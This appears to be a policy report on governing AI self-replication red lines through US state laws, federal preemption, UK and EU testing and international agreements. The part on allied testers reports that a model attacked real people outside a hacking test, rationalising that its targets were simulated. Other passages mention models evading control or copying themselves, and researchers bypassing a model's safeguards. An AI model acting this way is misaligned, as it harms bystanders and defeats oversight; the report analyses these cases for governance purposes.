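State offices can also receive proposals. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of frontier models and developers every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and must consider input from academics. These definitions determine who has to comply but don't restrict what a model may do. In New York, the office that administers the RAISE Act, part of the state's financial services department, can go further by writing rules and considering additional reporting requirements. Scientists could ask it to make developers report each time a model copies itself without approval, even if nobody gets hurt. The public would still learn few details, because incident reports are exempt from public records laws and the states will publish only anonymised summaries, with California's starting in January 2027.

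### The release ban that New York dropped

New York's legislature originally passed a bill much closer to a red line. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through criminal conduct by a model acting on its own. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a release. Penalties would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

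Even this was ordinary risk regulation by the Beijing signatories' standard, because a developer could go ahead if it reduced the risk to a reasonable level. It also did not apply during training or evaluation. But it would have let a state block a release, a power no American authority has under an AI safety statute. The first version also came closer to the red line on replication. It counted an "escape of the model weights" and a model acting without a user's request as safety incidents, if the event gave evidence of greater danger. Developers would have had to describe how they tested whether a model could evade control or help create another frontier model.

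Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature had agreed to rewrite it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On March 27, 2026, she signed the amendments, which replaced the original text with one modelled on SB 53. The original act was due to take effect 90 days after she signed it, around March 19, so its release ban may have been in force for about a week, though there is no sign that anybody used it.

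Her objection had some force. A developer would have had to guess what a court would later consider unreasonable, while a red line with a defined test would at least make clear what to avoid. The rewrite was weaker in some respects but stricter in others. It lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50. It also dropped the requirement that harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows.

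In California, SB 1047 would likewise have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and its sponsor, Scott Wiener, who later signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, came back with a transparency bill, SB 53. In both states, a majority of legislators voted for a release ban and a Democratic governor stopped it. So far, governors' worry about harming the industry has been at least as much of a political obstacle to state red lines as pressure from Washington.

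### What a state may agree with a foreign government

Article I, Section 10 of the Constitution restricts a state's ability to join an international red line. It forbids states to make treaties and requires the consent of Congress for any "agreement or compact" with a foreign power. Courts have also struck down state laws that interfered with federal foreign policy, even when the state had no agreement with a foreign government.

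Massachusetts lost a case of this kind, *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council*, in 2000. The state had restricted its agencies' purchases from companies that did business in Burma, in protest at the military government, and three months later Congress passed milder sanctions that the president could tighten or lift. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Massachusetts because the president could hardly offer Burma's rulers relief in return for reforms if a state kept punishing companies for doing business there. A state that boycotted companies for working with Chinese AI developers would run the same risk if Congress had put the president in charge of such dealings. A safety rule that treats every developer alike is much easier to defend.

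*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is more worrying for the states, because the California law at issue only required disclosure, as SB 53 mostly does. It ordered insurers to reveal details of policies that they or related companies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and heirs could make claims. President Bill Clinton meanwhile agreed with Germany to settle such claims through a voluntary international process. Neither Congress nor the agreement expressly overrode state disclosure laws, but the Court held, by five votes to four, that California's pressure on the insurers conflicted with the president's more conciliatory approach.

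The talks with China could create a similar conflict. If the two countries signed an agreement to exchange AI incident reports in confidence, a developer might argue that no state could demand the same reports. The two governments have so far promised only to exchange views and open a channel, which is much less definite than the German agreement. The Court has also since narrowed the president's power. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), it refused to let President George W. Bush override a state's criminal procedure by memorandum, even to comply with a judgment of the International Court of Justice.

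*United States v. California* is the best guide to what agreements a state can sign. California and Quebec each require large polluters to hold a permit for every tonne of greenhouse gas they emit. The two governments agreed to hold joint permit auctions and accept each other's permits, so a refinery near Los Angeles could comply with a permit issued in Quebec. The first Trump administration sued in October 2019, arguing that California was conducting its own foreign policy.

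In March 2020 William Shubb, a federal district judge in Sacramento, ruled that the agreement was neither a treaty nor a compact that needed Congress's consent. Treaties in the constitutional sense are things like military alliances and transfers of territory, not permit markets. The agreement didn't need consent as a compact because, under its terms, the state's own regulations bound its companies, no joint body had power to regulate anyone, and each side could change its rules or leave. In July Shubb also rejected the claim that the agreement interfered with foreign policy. The government had relied on Trump's decision to withdraw from the Paris climate agreement, but Shubb found no clear federal policy that the permit market contradicted. The Justice Department appealed, then dropped the case after Biden took office, so no higher court has ruled on it.

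A state could copy that design for a red line:

1. California passes its own ban on releasing a model that completes a defined self-replication test without human approval.
2. Quebec, or another foreign government, passes a similar ban under its own law.
3. The two sign a text in which they promise to consult before changing the test and to accept results from each other's laboratories.
4. Each enforces only its own ban, and either can withdraw.

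The arrangement would become much riskier if a joint board decided which models to release, or if California promised never to repeal its ban. Making one side's law depend on what the other does would also add risk, since courts treat that as evidence of a true compact. These constraints rule out much of what the IDAIS signatories want from an international agreement, above all a limit that a government cannot abandon when a competitor pulls ahead.

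Shubb's ruling does not bind other courts, and an AI agreement would be harder to defend than a permit market. Trump's wish to leave the Paris agreement had little to do with trade in permits, but his officials have explicitly rejected international governance of AI. A partner such as China would also raise security questions that Quebec does not. States do sign nonbinding agreements, even with China. In 2017, a few days after Trump announced the Paris withdrawal, Governor Jerry Brown agreed with China's science ministry to cooperate on clean technology. A similar memorandum on AI testing methods would probably be lawful if it were nonbinding, although federal export controls would still apply to anything technical that California shared.

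The Logan Act of 1799 could apply to scientists who approach foreign governments themselves. Under the act, US citizens can be imprisoned for up to three years if they deal with a foreign government without authority, intending to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States or to defeat American measures. Prosecutors have brought only two known indictments, the last in 1852, and have never won a conviction. An American who explains a red line to Chinese officials at a conference is at little risk, but advising Beijing to hold out against the American position in the SI Dialogue would be closer to what the act prohibits. Even an unlikely prosecution could make a university nervous.

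### The federal campaign against state AI laws

Trump has mostly tried to remove state AI laws without a statute. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging such laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of a federal broadband programme's money not meant for building networks. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

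An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, normally requires an act of Congress or a regulation issued under powers Congress has granted. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has repeatedly objected on these grounds. The administration can still sue, and a state that fears losing money or spending years in court may back down before a court rules.

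Lawsuits may have helped push Colorado to weaken its AI law before any court had ruled. The state's 2024 act dealt with discrimination by AI systems, not catastrophic risk. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker law based mostly on notices to consumers. It is hard to tell how much the lawsuits contributed, since Polis had expressed doubts about the original act when he signed it. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override laws like Colorado's 2024 act wherever they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. Colorado had already repealed the act by then (Sequeira 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

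The order has not stopped other states from passing AI laws. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that six months later, states were increasingly passing such laws, though with narrower targets than before. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 the following July. As of early December 2026, all three frontier laws stand. The task force has won no court ruling that displaces a state AI law, the trade commission's statement is still a proposal, and Congress has not passed a preemption statute.

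SB 53 would quickly give way if Congress did pass a preemption law, because it does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, and this exception could matter sooner. If a classified testing agreement with the NSA forbade a company to disclose a finding, the company could argue that SB 53 did not require it to report the finding to California.

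### One national rule or several

Supporters of a single national rule can reasonably argue that because a developer trains one model for the whole country, the strictest state can in effect decide for everyone, including people who never voted there. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan gave uniformity as a main reason for their federal draft, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The federal government also has the intelligence agencies and the weapons laboratories, while California's reports go to an emergency services office. An American negotiator who offered China a limit on self-replication would need to promise that every American developer would follow it, including those in states with no AI law.

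The states can reply that there is no national rule yet, so removing theirs would leave only voluntary promises. Many of their officials want Congress to act, and in September 2026 the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* announced that 26 attorneys general from both parties had asked for a comprehensive federal framework. The complaint about a patchwork of conflicting rules is also weak for frontier models, because the three states use the same thresholds and nearly the same definitions. A developer that reports incidents within 72 hours and hires the auditor Illinois requires has met the strictest version of both duties. All three laws let a developer satisfy the incident rules by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has approved. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier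 AI* explains that Illinois will accept a federal system only if it also includes independent audits.

On present evidence, the states have the stronger case in this argument, at least until a federal law exists. Congress has also drawn on the language of their laws, as in the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk. The point about negotiating with China is much weaker because the federal government isn't offering China a limit.

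The outcome now depends mostly on the wording of that bill. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws. States could still enforce general consumer law, which they already use against developers. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes how eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 for allegedly marketing its products as safe while rushing its safety tests. If a model copied itself, such a suit could punish the developer only for misleading claims about the model.

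A state ban on self-replication would not clearly fall within any of the three areas, so it might survive the bill as introduced, though a developer would test that in court. On November 19, Trahan proposed a safer solution called "floor preemption", under which federal rules would be a minimum and more protective state laws would stand. With Democrats about to control the House, that version has a better chance than it did in the summer. Somebody would still have to decide which state laws are more protective. A 72-hour deadline is stricter than a 15-day one, but a state law that banned self-replication and required no audits would be stricter than the federal rules in one respect and weaker in another.

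## What allied governments can do without Washington

A US state may not make a treaty, but a foreign government can pass its own ban and ask other governments to match it. Several American allies also test frontier models, and the European Union already has binding rules for their developers. But these governments share a difficulty, which is that companies elsewhere build the models. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, according to UN panel figures that Brookings cites.

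### Britain's testers and their access

Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, would probably give scientists with a proposed red line the most informed hearing. The institute says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and an advisory board that includes Yoshua Bengio, a co-founder of IDAIS. Bengio's seat does not give scientists a formal way to submit proposals, and the institute cannot prohibit anything, but its staff could discuss a replication test with him in detail and then run it.

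Allied governments have already studied behaviour that comes close to the red lines and that American security tests neglect. During a hacking test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the test in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

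The model may not have been trying to mislead anybody, so this is not quite the deception that the Beijing signatories wanted to rule out. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning could accept a bad excuse as an honest mistake, so the researchers advised testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. The institute also named the American model when it published the finding, which CAISI has apparently stopped doing.

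The institute depends on developers' goodwill. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute for testing. This was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Later that month it emerged that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from the institute until US officials had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models.

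The official also said this had been US policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with the institute's test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the same month, unless the Americans had tested it first. The request reportedly covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and two smaller OpenAI models, all of which had gone on sale on September 22 (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). By the time the public heard of the request, Britain could no longer test those three models before release.

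The administration reversed itself within weeks. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that American developers may again give Britain early access without offending the White House. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said he was very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models. But he would not promise that the arrangement would last, and said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

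He has reason to be cautious, because the terms could change again without anyone in London being told. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House planned to show the details of its testing framework only to participating companies, which left allies unsure what the framework contained.

Washington has something to lose from another cutoff. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher quoted by The Next Web, thinks the British institute has more overall capacity than CAISI, so a model the British don't test may reach the public with less scrutiny. But Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change argued that US officials could see foreign institutes' early access as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. If he is right, Britain's access will become less secure as its tests become more useful for enforcing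 a red line.

Britain could make testing compulsory. In August Narayan defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). A law would stop a developer from selling an untested model in Britain, but it could not make the developer hand over a model for testing if the US government had forbidden it. The developer would then presumably keep the model out of Britain.

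### The export restrictions of June 2026

The US government had forbidden it three months before the September dispute. Anthropic describes the sequence of events in two posts, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. A few trusted partners received Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work |
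| June 12 | The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone |
| June 26 | The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The department lifted the controls on both models |
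| July 1 | Fable 5 returned worldwide, while Anthropic was still discussing with the government which foreign partners could have Mythos 5 |

The controls lasted 18 days. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made the model identify some software flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find the same flaws. It had a commercial interest in saying so, but anyone with access to those models could check the claim.

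The interruption was short for ordinary users abroad but longer for foreign security staff, because Mythos 5 went back to American organisations first. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after Anthropic had released its successor. On June 22, while the controls were in force, the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had jointly warned organisations to patch their software faster (Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026)). Anthropic's customers in all five countries then had no access to the model the company considered best at finding software flaws.

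It is less clear whether the British testers lost access. They had helped to probe Fable's safeguards before its launch, and the order's wording was broad enough to cover them, but Anthropic's posts do not settle the question. By July the testers were working on Mythos 5. Chatham House argued that shutting out foreign institutes weakens both the evidence and the trust that governments would need in a shared crisis.

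A University of Surrey paper recommended that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee might give British testers each model no later than ten days after the Americans get it. Washington could still suspend the guarantee on security grounds, but it would have to break a written promise to an ally, which is more awkward than making a quiet request to a company.

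Many governments would rather build their own models. Kerry (2026) noted in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* that some 46 countries are paying for about 135 "sovereign AI" projects, and that the EU's technology chief called the June cutoff another wake-up call. A national model protects a country's hospitals and banks from losing their software overnight, but it does little to help enforce a red line, because French testers can't learn from a French model whether the next American one can copy itself.

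The order also showed that existing law lets the US government take a frontier model off the market in an afternoon. No ally has that power over an American developer in the United States. A future administration that wanted to enforce a prohibition would therefore have some legal authority to build on, but export controls are poorly suited to the task because they regulate who may have a model. A model that copies itself is dangerous even if only Americans have it.

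### What the ten institutes have agreed

The international network of institutes works mainly to make test results comparable across countries, which makes the tests more useful. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Britain became its coordinator after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the network also took its present name (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

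The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the members published in February 2026. Most are rules of good laboratory practice. Testers should decide what they are testing for before they start, describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, state how uncertain the results are, and check transcripts for errors. They should also decide whether to measure the best a model can do or how it performs in ordinary use.

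Shared testing practices matter for a red line because they help governments resolve conflicting results. British testers might find that a model copied itself in three attempts out of ten, while Singaporean testers found that it never did. Without shared practices, the developer would cite the Singaporean result and its critics the British one. With them, the two teams could compare their tools, prompts and the time they allowed, and work out which result to believe.

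But none of the eight points defines what result would be too dangerous. The members also had not agreed on whether a test should start from a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, or on how much testers should publish. Canada's institute has since argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding details that would help an attacker, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network finished its first full guidance document around its July 2026 meeting in Seoul and plans to work next on AI agents, where a replication test would fit.

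The United States is still a member of the network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI's purpose there is to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. CAISI is also mandated to guard against burdensome foreign regulation, so its staff would probably resist turning shared methods into shared limits. The other nine members could adopt a threshold among themselves, and Britain and Australia already have an agreement to share research findings. But the nine would still need access to American models to test them, and China is not in the network, though a threshold should also cover its developers.

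### Binding developers through the European market

Unlike the network and the British institute, the EU can impose legal duties on AI developers. Its AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. The strictest duties on model developers apply to those whose models pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2025, these developers have had to test their models (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

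The act's preamble lists the risk that models will copy themselves or train other models, which is the subject of the first Beijing red line. A code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance goes further by requiring signatories to always assess four risks, including loss of control. They must decide in advance how much risk they would accept, and hold back any model that exceeds that limit. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

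This is broadly the Venice scheme, with a public authority above the developer. It is still risk regulation, not a prohibition, because the developer chooses the maximum risk it will accept. The EU AI Act does prohibit some practices, such as social scoring, but these bans concern what people do with AI, and none matches any of the Beijing red lines. The act therefore contains both parts of a binding red line, a list of banned practices and a set of duties on frontier models, but the EU has not yet combined them.

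The European Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts these published powers with the American process, in which a classified threshold determines which models the government sees first. The paper also notes that developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator, and that the code asks for "appropriate access" for outside testers without defining it. Companies are more willing to let British testers in because those testers can only report anything alarming they find.

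Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to require them to withdraw a model. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the EU finalised in 2026, put a 16-month delay on the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications, but did not delay these powers.

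The act is weakest when a model is not for sale in Europe. It largely exempts research and testing before release. A company that used a self-copying model only inside its American offices would probably have no obligations under the act, even though an escaped copy could reach a European server within minutes. American restrictions can limit the act's reach further, as when Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations. The AI Office might get around this when a developer also sells a safer version of the same underlying model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. It could demand access to the version on sale and test the underlying model without its safeguards.

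Market access also gives the EU less leverage over models' abilities than over conduct. A developer that had to keep better records of every copy its agents make would probably do so for all its customers, as it does with the state laws. If the EU banned any model able to copy itself, a developer would have to either leave Europe or remove skills that its programming customers everywhere pay for. It might well leave, and European businesses would then complain to Brussels more than the developer would. A European red line on replication would work better if it banned letting a model copy itself outside the developer's control and required proof of containment before sale.

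### Trade threats

Any government that enforces such a rule against an American company also risks retaliation from the president. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs against countries that tax or regulate American technology companies in ways he considers unfair. That June he broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due.

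The EU has been harder to move. It fined Google €2.95 billion for abusing its position in online advertising in September 2025, days after Trump threatened tariffs and export restrictions against countries with such rules. In December the US trade representative's office named European companies that could face fees or restrictions in return, including Mistral, the French AI developer. The EU kept the AI Act but postponed its high-risk rules. European companies had also been asking for that delay, so it is unclear how much of it was due to Washington.

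The two cases suggest that US pressure works best on a country that sells most of its exports to the United States and would give up only a tax by yielding. A narrow red line should be easier to defend than either a tax or an advertising fine, because it takes no money from a company that obeys it. It would be harder to defend if the AI Office had to order a leading American developer to withdraw a model that millions of Europeans use. The Commission has never done this, and the developer would ask the White House for help the same day.

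### What governments proposed in Geneva

Rules in one market reach only the developers who sell there, so reaching the rest would require negotiating a wider agreement. All 193 UN members could take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, but the United States sent only a working-level official. This gave its allies more room than usual to influence the discussion, though they used it cautiously.

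The EU had the most to offer because it already bans some uses of AI. Its statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), warned of a race to the bottom and called for policy based on independent evidence, but did not ask other countries to prohibit anything. Settling the evidence first makes some sense, since governments that disagree about what models can do will not agree on what to forbid, but the EU passed its own law without waiting for a UN panel.

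Costa Rica's proposal was more specific. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' session on safety, *Thematic discussion 3*, its representative, who co-chaired the session, proposed that before the 2027 dialogue countries agree on shared terms, comparable classes of risk and compatible incident reports, and prepare to recognise each other's tests and audits. She called this "minimal viable interoperability". The proposal wouldn't prohibit anything, but mutual recognition would still help the drafters of a red line. If a model failed a replication test in Seoul, the result would also count in San José, and a small country could act on it without its own laboratory.

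Japan's representative said his government has been comparing the code of conduct that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima process with the framework used in Southeast Asia, and has found many more similarities than gaps. An Indian technology company's representative warned that such comparisons can mislead. His firm had tried to automate them and found that "transparency" means explaining a model's behaviour in one text and keeping adequate logs in another. Anyone comparing rules on self-copying would likewise need to check what "human approval" means in each text.

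Britain plans to pursue common safety standards through the G20 in 2027, but the G20 works by consensus and the United States is a member, so Washington could block them. A group of willing governments could act without US agreement. Chatham House urged countries to use the Geneva meeting as a foundation for cooperation among middle powers, meaning countries with real influence but no leading AI industry. They already have places where scientists can meet, as Singapore showed with the 2026 Singapore Consensus.

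Such a group would need an agreement short enough for its members to sign. It might commit each member to bar the sale of any model whose developer cannot show that it prevents unapproved copying, to accept the other members' test results, and to tell them immediately about an escape. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada could make that commitment without asking Washington. No frontier developer would lightly give up their combined market. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada already have institutes in the network, and the EU has its AI Office there.

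### The organisation in Shanghai

China is offering governments a different place to negotiate. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Its headquarters is tentatively planned for Shanghai. Brookings reports that Chinese officials present it as a platform for innovation cooperation. Security governance is one of eight areas covered by a related Chinese action plan.

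Much of the organisation's appeal is unrelated to prohibitions, because China can supply some of the computing power, skills and models that many governments want most. The choice is harder for a government that wants red lines. Joining would give it regular access to China, which along with the United States has the developers that red lines most need to bind. The network of institutes cannot provide that access. But the government would also have to accept China as host and largest member of an organisation that would be judging Chinese companies. After June 2026, it may also worry that Washington would hesitate to send it the next American model.

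Governments that stay out of the organisation can still work with China. The UN dialogue includes both powers. In July a Chinese state research academy also invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models, which would let a foreign institute compare tests with Chinese colleagues without its government joining anything. Undecided governments could ask Beijing for something in return for joining, such as a commitment that Chinese developers will submit their models to a replication test whose results all members can see. They could judge from Beijing's answer whether the organisation is meant to restrain anyone.

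### The treaty that banned landmines

Campaigners for red lines sometimes cite the Mine Ban Treaty as a precedent for acting without the United States. Canada invited governments to negotiate outside the slow UN disarmament forum. The Clinton administration joined the final talks but wanted an exception for Korea, where mines help to defend the border with the North. The other governments refused to weaken the text. In December 1997, 122 states signed a complete ban on using, making, stockpiling or transferring antipersonnel mines. The United States, Russia and China did not sign.

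For 25 years the United States nonetheless behaved much like a member of the treaty. It has made no antipersonnel mines since 1997 and has used hardly any since the Gulf War of 1991, and it became the largest donor to mine clearance. In 2014 President Obama limited their use to Korea. The treaty was not the only reason, since Congress had stopped exports in 1992 and the United States had little need for minefields in the wars it fought in those years. But the ban made mines an embarrassment, and nearly all of America's NATO allies had joined it.

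American restraint on antipersonnel mines did not last. Trump lifted Obama's limits in 2020 and Biden restored them in 2022. In 2024 Biden agreed to send mines to Ukraine, a party to the treaty, and in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled Biden's policy. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, had also left the treaty by February 2026, leaving about 160 members. So a treaty without the great powers changed American practice while giving up mines had little military downside, but it lost support in Washington and among its members when a war in Europe made mines look useful again. An AI treaty would face this problem from the start, because the American government already considers AI decisive in its rivalry with China.

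Landmines and self-copying models also spread differently. Mozambique could clear its minefields and protect its farmers even if the Pentagon kept mines in storage. But if Europe, Japan and Canada all banned self-copying models, their citizens would be no safer from a copy that escaped from a data centre in Texas.

The countries that banned mines had no leverage over American mine makers, whose customer was the Pentagon. Allied governments have more leverage over American AI companies, which sell to hospitals, banks and ministries all over the world and are counting on that revenue to pay for their data centres. A treaty among those customers could cost the companies money from the first day. The threat is credible only if the customers can do without the models for a while, as they did for 18 days in June 2026.
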